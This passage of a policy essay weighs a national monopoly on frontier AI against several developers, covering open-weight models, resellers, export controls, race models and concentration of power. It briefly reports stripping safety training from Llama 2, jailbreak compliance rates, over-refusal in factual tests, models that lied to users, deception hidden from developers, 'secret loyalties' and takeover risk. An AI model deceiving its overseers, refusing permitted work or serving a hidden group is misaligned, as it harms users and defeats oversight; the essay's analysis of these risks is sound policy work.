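It is harder to say whether the gap is closing. On the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis scale, the best open models scored 54 in April and the leading closed model scored 60, according to the company's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Mozilla put the difference at three points in September. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). These figures are hard to compare because the tests in the index change between versions, which is why Raschka avoided it.

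Mozilla also estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can currently manage tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but a few strong closed releases would change that forecast. In the comparison of 17 tests, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which doesn't suggest steady convergence.

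Many users would currently lose little by switching to open models. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software and has an interest in the answer, finds that open and closed models can both handle tasks of under eight hours. In early September the best open model cost about 60 percent as much as the leading closed one. People who need a model for longer tasks or the hardest ones would lose the most.

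All of these measurements come from a market in which several closed developers compete, and a monopoly would end that competition. If the licensed company slowed down, because its regulator demanded it or because it had no rivals, open models would gain on it. At their present pace, a three-month pause would be enough for them to match the best closed model's score on the Progress Index.

The gap could also widen. American laboratories accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a better one's answers. The better the licensed company guards its model, the less its competitors can learn this way. If the company kept its best models for government use, competitors could not distill them.

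### Foreign services

Many developers abroad also run models on their own servers and offer them through a website or an app, often free. For Americans, the strongest foreign services are mostly Chinese. The marketplace figures count use by model and don't show how much of it goes to servers in China.

Residents of most countries already depend on foreign AI services. If Finland licensed a single national AI developer, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would become unlicensed providers, and the licensed product would probably be much worse than all three from the start. Only the United States, and perhaps China, could expect a national monopoly to start with the best model.

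Governments have already tried to keep out a foreign AI service. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea had new downloads of the app suspended from February until April, but people who had already installed it could keep using it.

### Resold access

Some people buy access to closed models from unauthorised sellers. In a December 2024 lawsuit, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to reach AI models on its cloud service and selling that access to others. These buyers face no capability gap because they are using the licensed model.

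When people buy access through a reseller, the licensed company still runs the model and applies its safeguards, but it no longer knows who the users are. The company can look for accounts that appear to be reselling access and close them, whereas a regulator can't close a foreign provider. Today a reseller that loses its accounts can switch to another company's model, but under a monopoly there would be no other licensed provider. However, resale would become more profitable if the monopolist raised its price or turned away many customers.

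Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of how much AI use passes through such sellers or what they charge.

### What attackers already use

In November 2026 the NCSC, the British government's cyber security agency, described people who already get their AI from outside the approved channels. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reports a rise in attacks since September by people using software agents that look for weaknesses in computer systems. Security teams had designed these agents to test their own defences.

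*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of AI tools, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers who use these tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people without them.

The same account also gives reasons not to put too much blame on the models. The agency found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those a typical attacker already has. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also easy to detect for now, though that could change if attackers start to favour stealth.

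These attackers are like the gamblers barred from legal sites. Closed providers already try to refuse them, so they went elsewhere even without a monopoly. Their use therefore doesn't count for or against a monopoly in the break-even calculation.

But if a monopoly also sent millions of ordinary customers to the same hosts and sellers, the larger trade in unlicensed AI could become cheaper and easier to use for everyone, including attackers. The illegal drug market likewise grew and adapted after the reformulation of OxyContin brought it new customers.

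### Unsanctioned use at work

Employers have restricted AI more often than governments have. In May 2023, Samsung barred staff from using chatbots after employees had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. Surveys suggest that such rules often fail. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, 78 percent of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy.

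These surveys are weak evidence of how people would respond to a licensing regime. Microsoft sells AI to employers and benefits when they believe their staff will use it anyway. Many of the 78 percent worked for companies that had neither provided nor banned AI tools. Almost all the tools were legal, so employees risked a reprimand at most. The surveys do show that people who find AI useful will often ignore a rule against it if the approved alternative is missing or worse.

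Companies themselves would probably comply. A large business has lawyers, auditors and customers who ask where their data goes, and it would have more to lose by using an unlicensed model than an employee would by using one on a phone. Most workplace spending on AI would then stay with the licensed provider even if much of the use did not, the reverse of the pattern in the Norwegian and Finnish gambling markets.

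### Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

When ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in 2023, researchers had an early chance to see what users do when a service disappears. At the end of March, the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT had no age checks. OpenAI withdrew the service and restored it on 28 April, after changing its privacy notices and adding an age check.

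*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, used the sudden announcement of Italy's ChatGPT block to study its effect on programmers. It compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where developers store code. If the two groups had been moving in parallel, any gap that opened after the block measures its effect. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

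In the same study, the two economists compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries, choosing the weights so that the mix matched Italy before the block. After the block, searches for tools that get round internet restrictions, and use of one such tool, rose significantly more in Italy than in the mix. They concluded that users adapted quickly and that adapting itself disrupted their work.

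*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, measured the quantity and quality of daily output for more than 36,000 GitHub users. Just after the block, less experienced Italians produced slightly more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The gains among less experienced users are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding of an average fall of a half, so the size of the early disruption is uncertain.

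The evidence on getting round the block is also indirect. It shows that more Italians looked for a way and that more used a common tool, but not what share of ChatGPT's users they were. The case also dates from 2023, when ChatGPT had few rivals of the same quality, so a determined user had a strong reason to get back to it. In 2026 a blocked user could open another chatbot, so users would be less likely to evade a block and much more likely to switch.

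### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person, including those in the United States, access to its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. Dutch gambling sites can apply a rule to individual players because they check every player's identity, but AI companies had no equivalent.

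According to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), who quoted Anthropic's statement the day after the order, the company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and had to exclude even its own foreign employees. Its other models stayed available. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to a notice to the Claude models that Willison published in August.

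The episode is a seriously flawed test of where users would go. Customers had used Anthropic's two models for only three days after their release on 9 June, so few can have come to depend on them. They could also fall back on Anthropic's older models or buy from its competitors, whereas a monopoly regime would leave them only the licensee. The order applied everywhere at once, so there is no unaffected country to use as a comparison. Within days of the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model, so any rise in open-weight use that month could have been due to that release as well as the order.

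Nobody appears to have published figures on where users of the two models went. The closest thing to evidence is Yicai Global's report that, as of 22 November, Chinese models had led in weekly tokens on OpenRouter for thirty straight weeks. That lead began in the week ending 3 May, so the order didn't start the shift towards Chinese models, though it may have added to it.

In July, Willison thought OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty about access to Fable. Part of that uncertainty was about Anthropic's own decisions on which subscriptions would include the model. If he was right, these customers moved from one legal American company to another, as one would expect while such companies exist.

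A researcher with the marketplace's records could better estimate the diversion share for people who lose access to a new model. They could compare customers who tried Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with customers who had similar habits but didn't try it, and measure how differently the two groups' use of Chinese models, other Anthropic models and OpenAI's models changed over the following weeks. The estimate would still come from early adopters, who are likely to switch more readily than most.

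The episode gives much firmer evidence about enforcement. One letter to a company under American jurisdiction removed a hosted model from the whole world the same day. It couldn't have done this to an open-weight model, and the advantage it gained didn't last long. Amazon Ergo, which anyone has been able to download since 1 December, matches Fable 5's score on the Progress Index, 175 days after Fable 5 came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it on 4 November, after 148. (An equal overall score doesn't mean equal skill at hacking or biology, which is what a government worried about national security would care about.)

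### Stopping others from training

A government that wants to shut out unlicensed AI can try to prevent rivals from training models or prevent people from using existing ones. Training is easier to restrict because it depends on the concentrated chip supply that Belfield described.

A government could probably stop almost all unlicensed frontier training within its own borders, because the companies are few and well known and would have too much to lose by disobeying. Abroad, it would have to rely on export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier.

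They did so partly by using chips that the rules allowed. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, published in December 2024, took about two months on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the first version of the controls. This excludes earlier experiments and the company's other computing. The government also banned that type of chip in October 2023, but Chinese companies had already bought many of them.

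Smugglers also brought advanced chips into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived illegally in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, nearly 70 times as many as DeepSeek used for that run. The range is wide because smugglers don't report their sales, a problem that also affects figures for offshore gambling. Even 10,000 chips would have been enough for several runs of that size.

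The small gap doesn't mean the controls failed. A country short of chips can train a good model and still struggle to serve it to many millions of users, or to run the many experiments needed to develop the next one. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, but the gap might have been smaller than three months, or Chinese companies might have been ahead. Still, on public measures, a gap of a few months is about the most that four years of incomplete controls have secured.

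An American monopoly would add little to this. Closing the other American developers would leave Chinese developers with the same chips as before. Stricter controls could widen the gap, but a government could impose them just as easily without a monopoly.

### Stopping the use of published weights

Once developers publish weights, they lose control of them, as Khawam puts it, and export controls can then work only at the right choke points. No order to Moonshot or Amazon could delete the copies of their models that people have already downloaded. A government would have to act on whatever users need to run the models, which varies with the model's size.

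Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the model needs 1,100 gigabytes of fast memory. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so it takes eight just to hold the model. A server with eight H200s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nearly everyone who uses the largest open-weight models rents them from a host. Regulators could reach these hosts through their addresses, bank accounts and cloud contracts.

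A government could forbid domestic hosts to serve unlicensed models and expect most to obey. OpenRouter listed 131 companies that serve models by November, up from 78 a year earlier. That is more than the number of licensed gambling companies in the Netherlands, but a regulator could still manage it. The ban would stop much of the agent traffic, which depends on cheap bulk hosting. To restrict hosts abroad, the government would have to block websites and payments, which has had mixed results for gambling regulators.

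Users could also run small models at home. A gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with tens of billions of parameters if the user compresses it. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models of this size matched the best closed models of six to twelve months earlier. To stop people from running them at home, officials would have to inspect private computers or control the sale of graphics cards to gamers, and no democratic government has proposed either.

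A ban on use would have the most effect on businesses and on developers with large workloads, and the least on individuals with modest needs. Attackers would fall somewhere in between. They need only one host that doesn't vet its customers, or money to rent a few chips, and they have already accepted the risk of breaking the law.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

According to Mozilla, officials and lawmakers in Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own digital technology.

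The case for restricting open weights starts with the fact that publishing them is irreversible. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did within hours in June. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should hold back the weights of possibly dangerous models until someone had shown that publishing them was safe. Users can also remove safeguards from an open-weight model, including any that a licence required. *BadLlama*, a 2023 paper, reported stripping the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than 200 dollars.

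The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which found DeepSeek's models far easier to manipulate than American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This roughly 12-fold difference doesn't measure the relative harm of unlicensed AI, because complying with a harmful request doesn't necessarily cause harm and most users never make one. CAISI also works for a government that competes with China in AI.

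Opponents of a ban on open weights point to uses of open models that no company would serve. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for a language with no commercial market, and a model that diagnoses cassava disease offline on East African farmers' phones. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published everything. A licence for the few largest frontier developers wouldn't affect the first two, whose models are small, but a ban on all open weights would.

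The British agency's findings support both sides. Cheap open models were one reason attacks had become faster and cheaper, which is a real drawback of publishing weights. But the attackers gained no new ability, and the victims could have prevented nearly all the attacks with ordinary precautions. If that holds for future models, better security would achieve more than a ban. If the next open model gives attackers a new ability, or helps someone make a biological weapon, the agency's finding will no longer apply, and the model will already be on thousands of computers.

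Much also depends on whether Chinese companies keep publishing their models. If they do, an American ban on publishing would mainly determine whose models people download. Users who moved from the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, to the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, would lose no capability, because Kimi is already 84 days ahead. If Chinese companies stopped, because their government ordered it or because they wanted to earn more from their best work, American publishers would be the main remaining source and a ban would matter a great deal.

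The Manhattan Institute would rather compete with Chinese models than block them. American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security threats. The institute proposes requiring any laboratory that uses the exemption to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks. It argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around.

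Releasing American open models would resemble Norway's decision to let its gambling monopoly sell online casino games, which drew players away from foreign sites and may also have created new gamblers. The American models would probably win back some users, and they would be harder to misuse than DeepSeek's as long as users left the safeguards in place. But anyone who removed the safeguards would have a better model to misuse. The plan relies on evaluators to recognise a dangerous model before its release, because an open model can't be recalled afterwards.

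## Would one frontier developer be safer than several?

A monopoly could do little about models people have already downloaded, so most of its possible benefit depends on how the licensed developer would behave. Supporters expect a company with no domestic rival to take more care. Opponents doubt this and also worry about who would control the company.

### What a sole developer could do

A laboratory might notice a worrying behaviour in its newest model a week before launch. If a competitor is about to release something similar, the laboratory will lose customers by delaying, and the delay may achieve little because the public will get a comparable model anyway. A sole developer could investigate for three months without losing customers to a domestic rival, and a government that wanted a pause would have to stop only one organisation.

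One developer would also be easier to guard and inspect. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND research that found companies may need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights. A government could concentrate that help, and its best inspectors, on one project.

In a single project, all the country's safety researchers could also work together, using the same models and pool of chips. At present, a technique that makes a model more reliable is also a commercial advantage, so companies have reason to keep it to themselves.

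### A model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the worry about competition mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's system matters. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is c − s. The fastest team wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

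A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. When e is 1, the team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose there are n teams, none knows any team's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same safety level s. One team considers cutting its safety by a small amount x.

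- Its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Each race it wins instead of a rival is worth an extra s × e, so the expected gain is x × s × e / μ.
- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by x, so the expected cost is x/n.

A team gains more than it loses by cutting safety whenever s is above μ / (n × e), so teams keep cutting until s falls to that level. If μ / (n × e) is more than 1, they take full precautions. A team with no rivals gains nothing by rushing, so it always takes full precautions.

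The table gives the resulting risk of disaster when μ is 1. In the middle column, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader can be only as safe as its lead over the runner-up allows.

| Teams | Nobody knows capabilities, e = 1 | Everyone knows, e = 1 | Nobody knows, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% |

Risk rises with the number of teams in every column. But with three teams, halving their enmity cuts the risk from 67 to 33 percent, while removing one team cuts it only to 50 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to one way of reducing enmity. Developers promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit, so losing hurts less.

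Knowledge of rivals' capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it has a close competitor has a stronger reason to hurry. This is an argument against laws that make developers publish what their models can do, but not against publishing their precautions.

The results depend on how much corner-cutting matters compared with skill. If μ is 3, three teams take full precautions even when e is 1, because skill mostly decides the race. Extra teams also don't always increase risk. If each team knows only its own capability and e is 0.1, a third team lowers the risk slightly, from 39 to 38 percent, because the best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two and can take more care.

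The model also assumes that any team willing to go slowly can achieve full safety, that nobody regulates the race, and that the listed teams are the only ones. None of these assumptions is certain to hold under a national monopoly.

### How much faster do competitors go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. More capable AI is more dangerous, but safety knowledge grows over time, so a slower laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage. In the model, a catastrophe at one laboratory ruins all of them.

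In the model, three competing laboratories will each take an extra month only if a month's delay by all of them would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from, for example, 50 percent to more than 54 percent. If they chose their pace jointly, a rise from 50 to 50.1 percent would be enough. Part of the difference arises because each competitor counts only a third of the danger, but most of it comes from the prize for arriving early.

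| Arrangement in Gan's model | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common limit on research, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common limit on research, any delay | 69 months | 6% |

A single laboratory would choose the same pace as in the last row, because it would bear all the danger it created and have no competitors. So the model supports a binding speed limit on several companies as strongly as it supports a monopoly.

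The percentages are much less reliable than their order. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of arriving early so that three laboratories would race at the assumed speed. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, a common limit cuts it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 points compared with 69 in the main case. The laboratories in the model earn nothing from customers along the way, so they lose less by waiting than a real company would. Under the common limit they use only 0.06 percent of their computing power to improve their models, a level of restraint that no company or government has come close to.

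The model also leaves out foreign rivals. The common limit adds 51 months to the race, while the best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, are somewhere between three and ten months behind the best closed ones. A country that slowed down by 51 months would lose its lead long before it got most of the benefit, since even a full year's delay leaves the risk at 47 percent.

### How laboratories behave under competition

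Some companies' safety rules now take competitors into account. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if one company paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe. Both changes fit the race models' predictions, though a company that wanted looser rules for other reasons could also cite its competitors.

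*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds evidence from human participants that falling behind leads to unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, the most dangerous developer may be the one in third or fourth place, and licensing only a few companies could exclude it. But a monopolist would face the same pressure if foreign laboratories overtook it.

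Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each agreed to internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties or speed limit, so the incentive to hurry remains. The model suggests that extra safety work would lead the three laboratories to race faster, which would offset part of the benefit. If each spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall from 75 percent to about 54 percent. With a common speed limit as well, it would fall to 4 percent.

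Competition can also push companies to be more careful. In Forethought's analysis of a single Western project, Davidson and Hadshar say companies could scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which are safer. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models cooperated too readily with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. A monopolist would have no peer with the skill or motive to test its models this way.

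Customers have put less pressure on developers than Davidson and Hadshar hoped. One reader who replied to them on the forum LessWrong noted that in 2025 several companies released models that lied blatantly, and that many people, the reader included, switched to those models because they were more capable. The reader also expected customers to miss the worst faults, since a model that was deceiving its developers would behave well in everyday use.

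### Would the race with China slow down?

A single American developer would still have Chinese competitors. The United States government had no domestic competitors in producing plutonium for its weapons, but it was still careless during its race with the Soviet Union, when its plant at Hanford released radioactive material into the air and the Columbia River.

Davidson and Hadshar argue that the size of the American lead is what matters in this race. If the United States pooled all its chips in one project, it might get further ahead and could then pause without falling behind when its systems approached human ability. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically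 hard to stop and check for danger.

Some readers doubted that one project would go faster. One argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and debugging, and that a single organisation would probably make them worse than the best of several competitors would. Another pointed to nuclear fusion, where governments concentrated funding on one kind of large reactor and progress became very slow. A third replied that fusion may have had to wait for better magnets and materials. Slower progress would be an advantage for those who fear losing control of AI, but only if China slowed down too.

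Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes catastrophe more likely and leaves too little time for safety research, and that the winner may not gain decisive power over the loser. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which would make public debate about the risks harder. A national monopoly run by a government for military reasons would probably be more secretive than companies that have to sell their products.

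### Is one project harder to steal from?

Critics of Forethought's analysis argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. One reader illustrated this with invented figures. If a thief has a 50 percent chance of breaking into a single project, and splitting the effort among three projects cuts the chance at each to 33 percent, the chance that at least one break-in succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or 70 percent. For the three together to be as safe as the single project, the chance at each would have to fall to about 21 percent.

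This comparison assumes that the break-ins are independent and that any of the three models would be worth as much to the thief as the central project's model. If one company is well ahead, only its security matters for the best model. The weakest-link argument applies when several companies have nearly equal ability, but that is also when having several makes power less concentrated, which is the main reason to want more than one.

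Davidson and Hadshar accept that one project would probably have better security than several. But they expect that the US government could give two to five projects protection close to the highest standard, and they think several projects need only be secure enough, not as secure as one. They also expect a national project to attract earlier and more determined attacks, because China would take its creation as a sign that the United States considered AGI decisive. A large crash programme could also have more staff to bribe or infiltrate. In their example, a project with 1,000 employees replaces three companies with 100 each.

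One reader objected that this confuses the number of projects with the date a dangerous model appears. A single, better-funded project would produce such a model sooner, so thieves would come sooner, but it would still be harder to steal from at any given level of ability. That seems right about security, but a model stolen two years earlier would give defenders less time to prepare for it.

### Who controls the only developer?

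Forethought's researchers think centralisation is "probably net bad" mainly because of the power it would concentrate. If one organisation has much better AI than anyone else, nobody outside it has the skill to notice when it misbehaves. It has no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so it could keep them for itself and offer the public weaker ones at a high price. It would also work closely with the president, who can follow one project much more closely than five.

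In the worst case, a few people could use the project to seize power. Forethought is especially concerned about "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies in an AI system to serve its developers or some small group. A company could hide these from the public more easily than from competitors who studied its models. But fierce competition could also help conspirators by giving a hurried chief executive an excuse to skip checks.

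The researchers doubt that the legal limits they suggest for such a project, including the ban on lobbying, would hold, because a government can repeal them and the project could ignore them once it was powerful enough. Competition, by contrast, makes companies sell without a rule requiring it.

One developer would also be a single point of failure. A hidden fault in its model would affect every hospital, bank and ministry that used it at the same time, and they would have no other legal model to switch to. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, while organisations that used other security software kept working.

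### A regulator with one licensee

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. It can happen without bribery. A regulator of frontier AI would have to learn from developers how their models work and hire people who had worked for them and might want to go back.

A monopoly would be harder to regulate. With five licensees, officials can compare test results, ask one company whether another's excuse is plausible and suspend a licence without cutting off the public. With only one, they would have to accept the company's account of what is technically possible, and suspending its licence would shut down the country's frontier AI.

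Boeing is the only American manufacturer of large airliners, and the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, a congressional inquiry in 2020 blamed the agency for delegating too much work to Boeing without enough oversight. The agency could legally have grounded the aircraft after the first crash but did not.

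A government that both owned and regulated the developer would have a conflict of interest, as states do when they rely on revenue from their gambling monopolies. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes similar separations inside an AGI project. One team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and a different team would be responsible for reducing it. Staff could object formally through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve the objection. These are sensible substitutes for outside critics, but everyone involved would still depend on the project for a job.

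Several competing companies can capture a regulator too. When Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study, 15 named agenda-setting as a way industry influences policy. They mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Another danger of licensing is that established companies may ask for expensive requirements to keep newcomers out. That is a reason to be suspicious when a large developer asks for a licence, but a monopoly would exclude newcomers completely.

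### Do more developers mean more chances of disaster?

The strongest replies to Forethought concerned loss of control, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend and people can't stop it. One reader compared building an advanced system to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. If each draw carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, three projects drawing once each have a combined risk of 14 percent, even if none of them hurries.

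Several developers add more risk if their failures are independent. But frontier companies use similar methods, so they may all succeed or all fail together, depending on whether those methods are safe. In that case three projects would be hardly riskier than one.

It also assumes that one bad system does more harm than good systems can prevent. The reader believed this because people are easy to kill or threaten and hard to protect. Davidson and Hadshar argued that one responsible laboratory could change the outcome for everybody, by finding a reliable safety method or by proving that ordinary training produces deceptive systems. They thought it better to have five projects, two of which have solved the problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. They conceded that the single project could be better once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

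Another reader argued that a concentration of power matters only if people remain in charge of the AI. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from systems with the wrong goals at below 10 percent and admitted that they hadn't calculated how it compares with the risk of dictatorship. They answered that even someone who thinks loss of control is much more likely should hesitate to centralise, because doing so could speed up the race with China and so increase the risk of losing control. They added that some dictatorships might be worse than extinction.

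Their answer supports uncertainty more than it supports their conclusion. If loss of control is the larger danger, the case against one project rests mostly on a guess about China's response. One participant who had defended having several projects later became more worried about racing, and came to think that two would probably be better than either one or six.

### Would one project still end in disaster?

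The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligent AI, rejects both a single project and several. MIRI (2025) considered a single project under tight international controls, with all other development banned. It concluded, "By far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die."

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that better organisation won't make a superintelligent system safe, because nobody knows how to do that. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page accompanying their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an international team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can.

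Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the project's managers to see approving research as their job. The project would need someone to refuse thousands of proposals over decades, while scientists promised cures for cancer. They compare this with the Chernobyl test and the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, both in 1986. Each had been postponed three times, and those in charge went ahead the fourth time. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are less sure about institutions than about AI.

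This argument is against an assumption that both race models share, that time and care improve safety. In Gan's model, if safety research added no knowledge, a slower race would only expose people to danger for longer, and even a sole developer wouldn't slow down. So the benefit of a monopoly depends on how fast safety research progresses, which nobody has measured for systems more capable than people. A patient developer could be much safer than three hasty ones if progress is moderate, but who builds the system makes little difference if progress is close to zero.

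MIRI's researchers would stop frontier AI development altogether until people know how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls a halt the only acceptable way to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. A halt would need the same control over chips and foreign developers as a worldwide monopoly. It would be simpler to police in one respect, since there would be no approved project where spies and employees could learn how to build a secret one.

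### A few licensees, or one shared model

A government could get many of the benefits of a monopoly without creating one. It could cut the number of developers to two or three, which helps somewhat in Gan's model and leaves at least one rival for comparison. It could also let the market do this. Davidson and Hadshar expect rising training costs to reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one, since there is room for two whenever total revenue is more than double the cost of training. To stop the leader pulling too far ahead, they suggest requiring it to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model.

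Their other compromise is the design described earlier, in which one project supplies models for many companies to adapt and sell. The project would only pre-train models, the long first stage in which they learn from vast amounts of text, and test them for catastrophic risks. This would end the race to train larger models without giving one company the whole market. But developers now get much of a model's ability from later training, in which they reward it for solving problems. If the companies did this later training themselves, they could race at that stage, and the project would have tested a weaker model than the one they sold. If the project did it, the companies would have much less left to compete over.

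Other schemes would have the companies share a project or resources without merging them. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which could absorb private development or exist alongside it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would arrange for laboratories to share chips and data, and charge a fee large enough to cover the added risk from faster progress. The fee would be very hard to set because it requires an agreed estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

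Gan finds that laboratories would also slow to the coordinated pace if they published every discovery immediately, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep their best work private. Foreign rivals would also read the published results.

### Can competitors legally agree to be careful?

American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the court held that competitors can't defend such an agreement by claiming that competition is unsafe.

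Narrower cooperation is easier to defend. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, rather than treat such cooperation as automatically illegal. Ventures that notify the government are also liable only for actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Laboratories could probably share test methods, warnings about dangerous behaviour and information about attacks. According to Gan, the accord signatories' promise to meet regularly to set standards has still raised antitrust concerns. Gan thinks the law should treat rules on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output.

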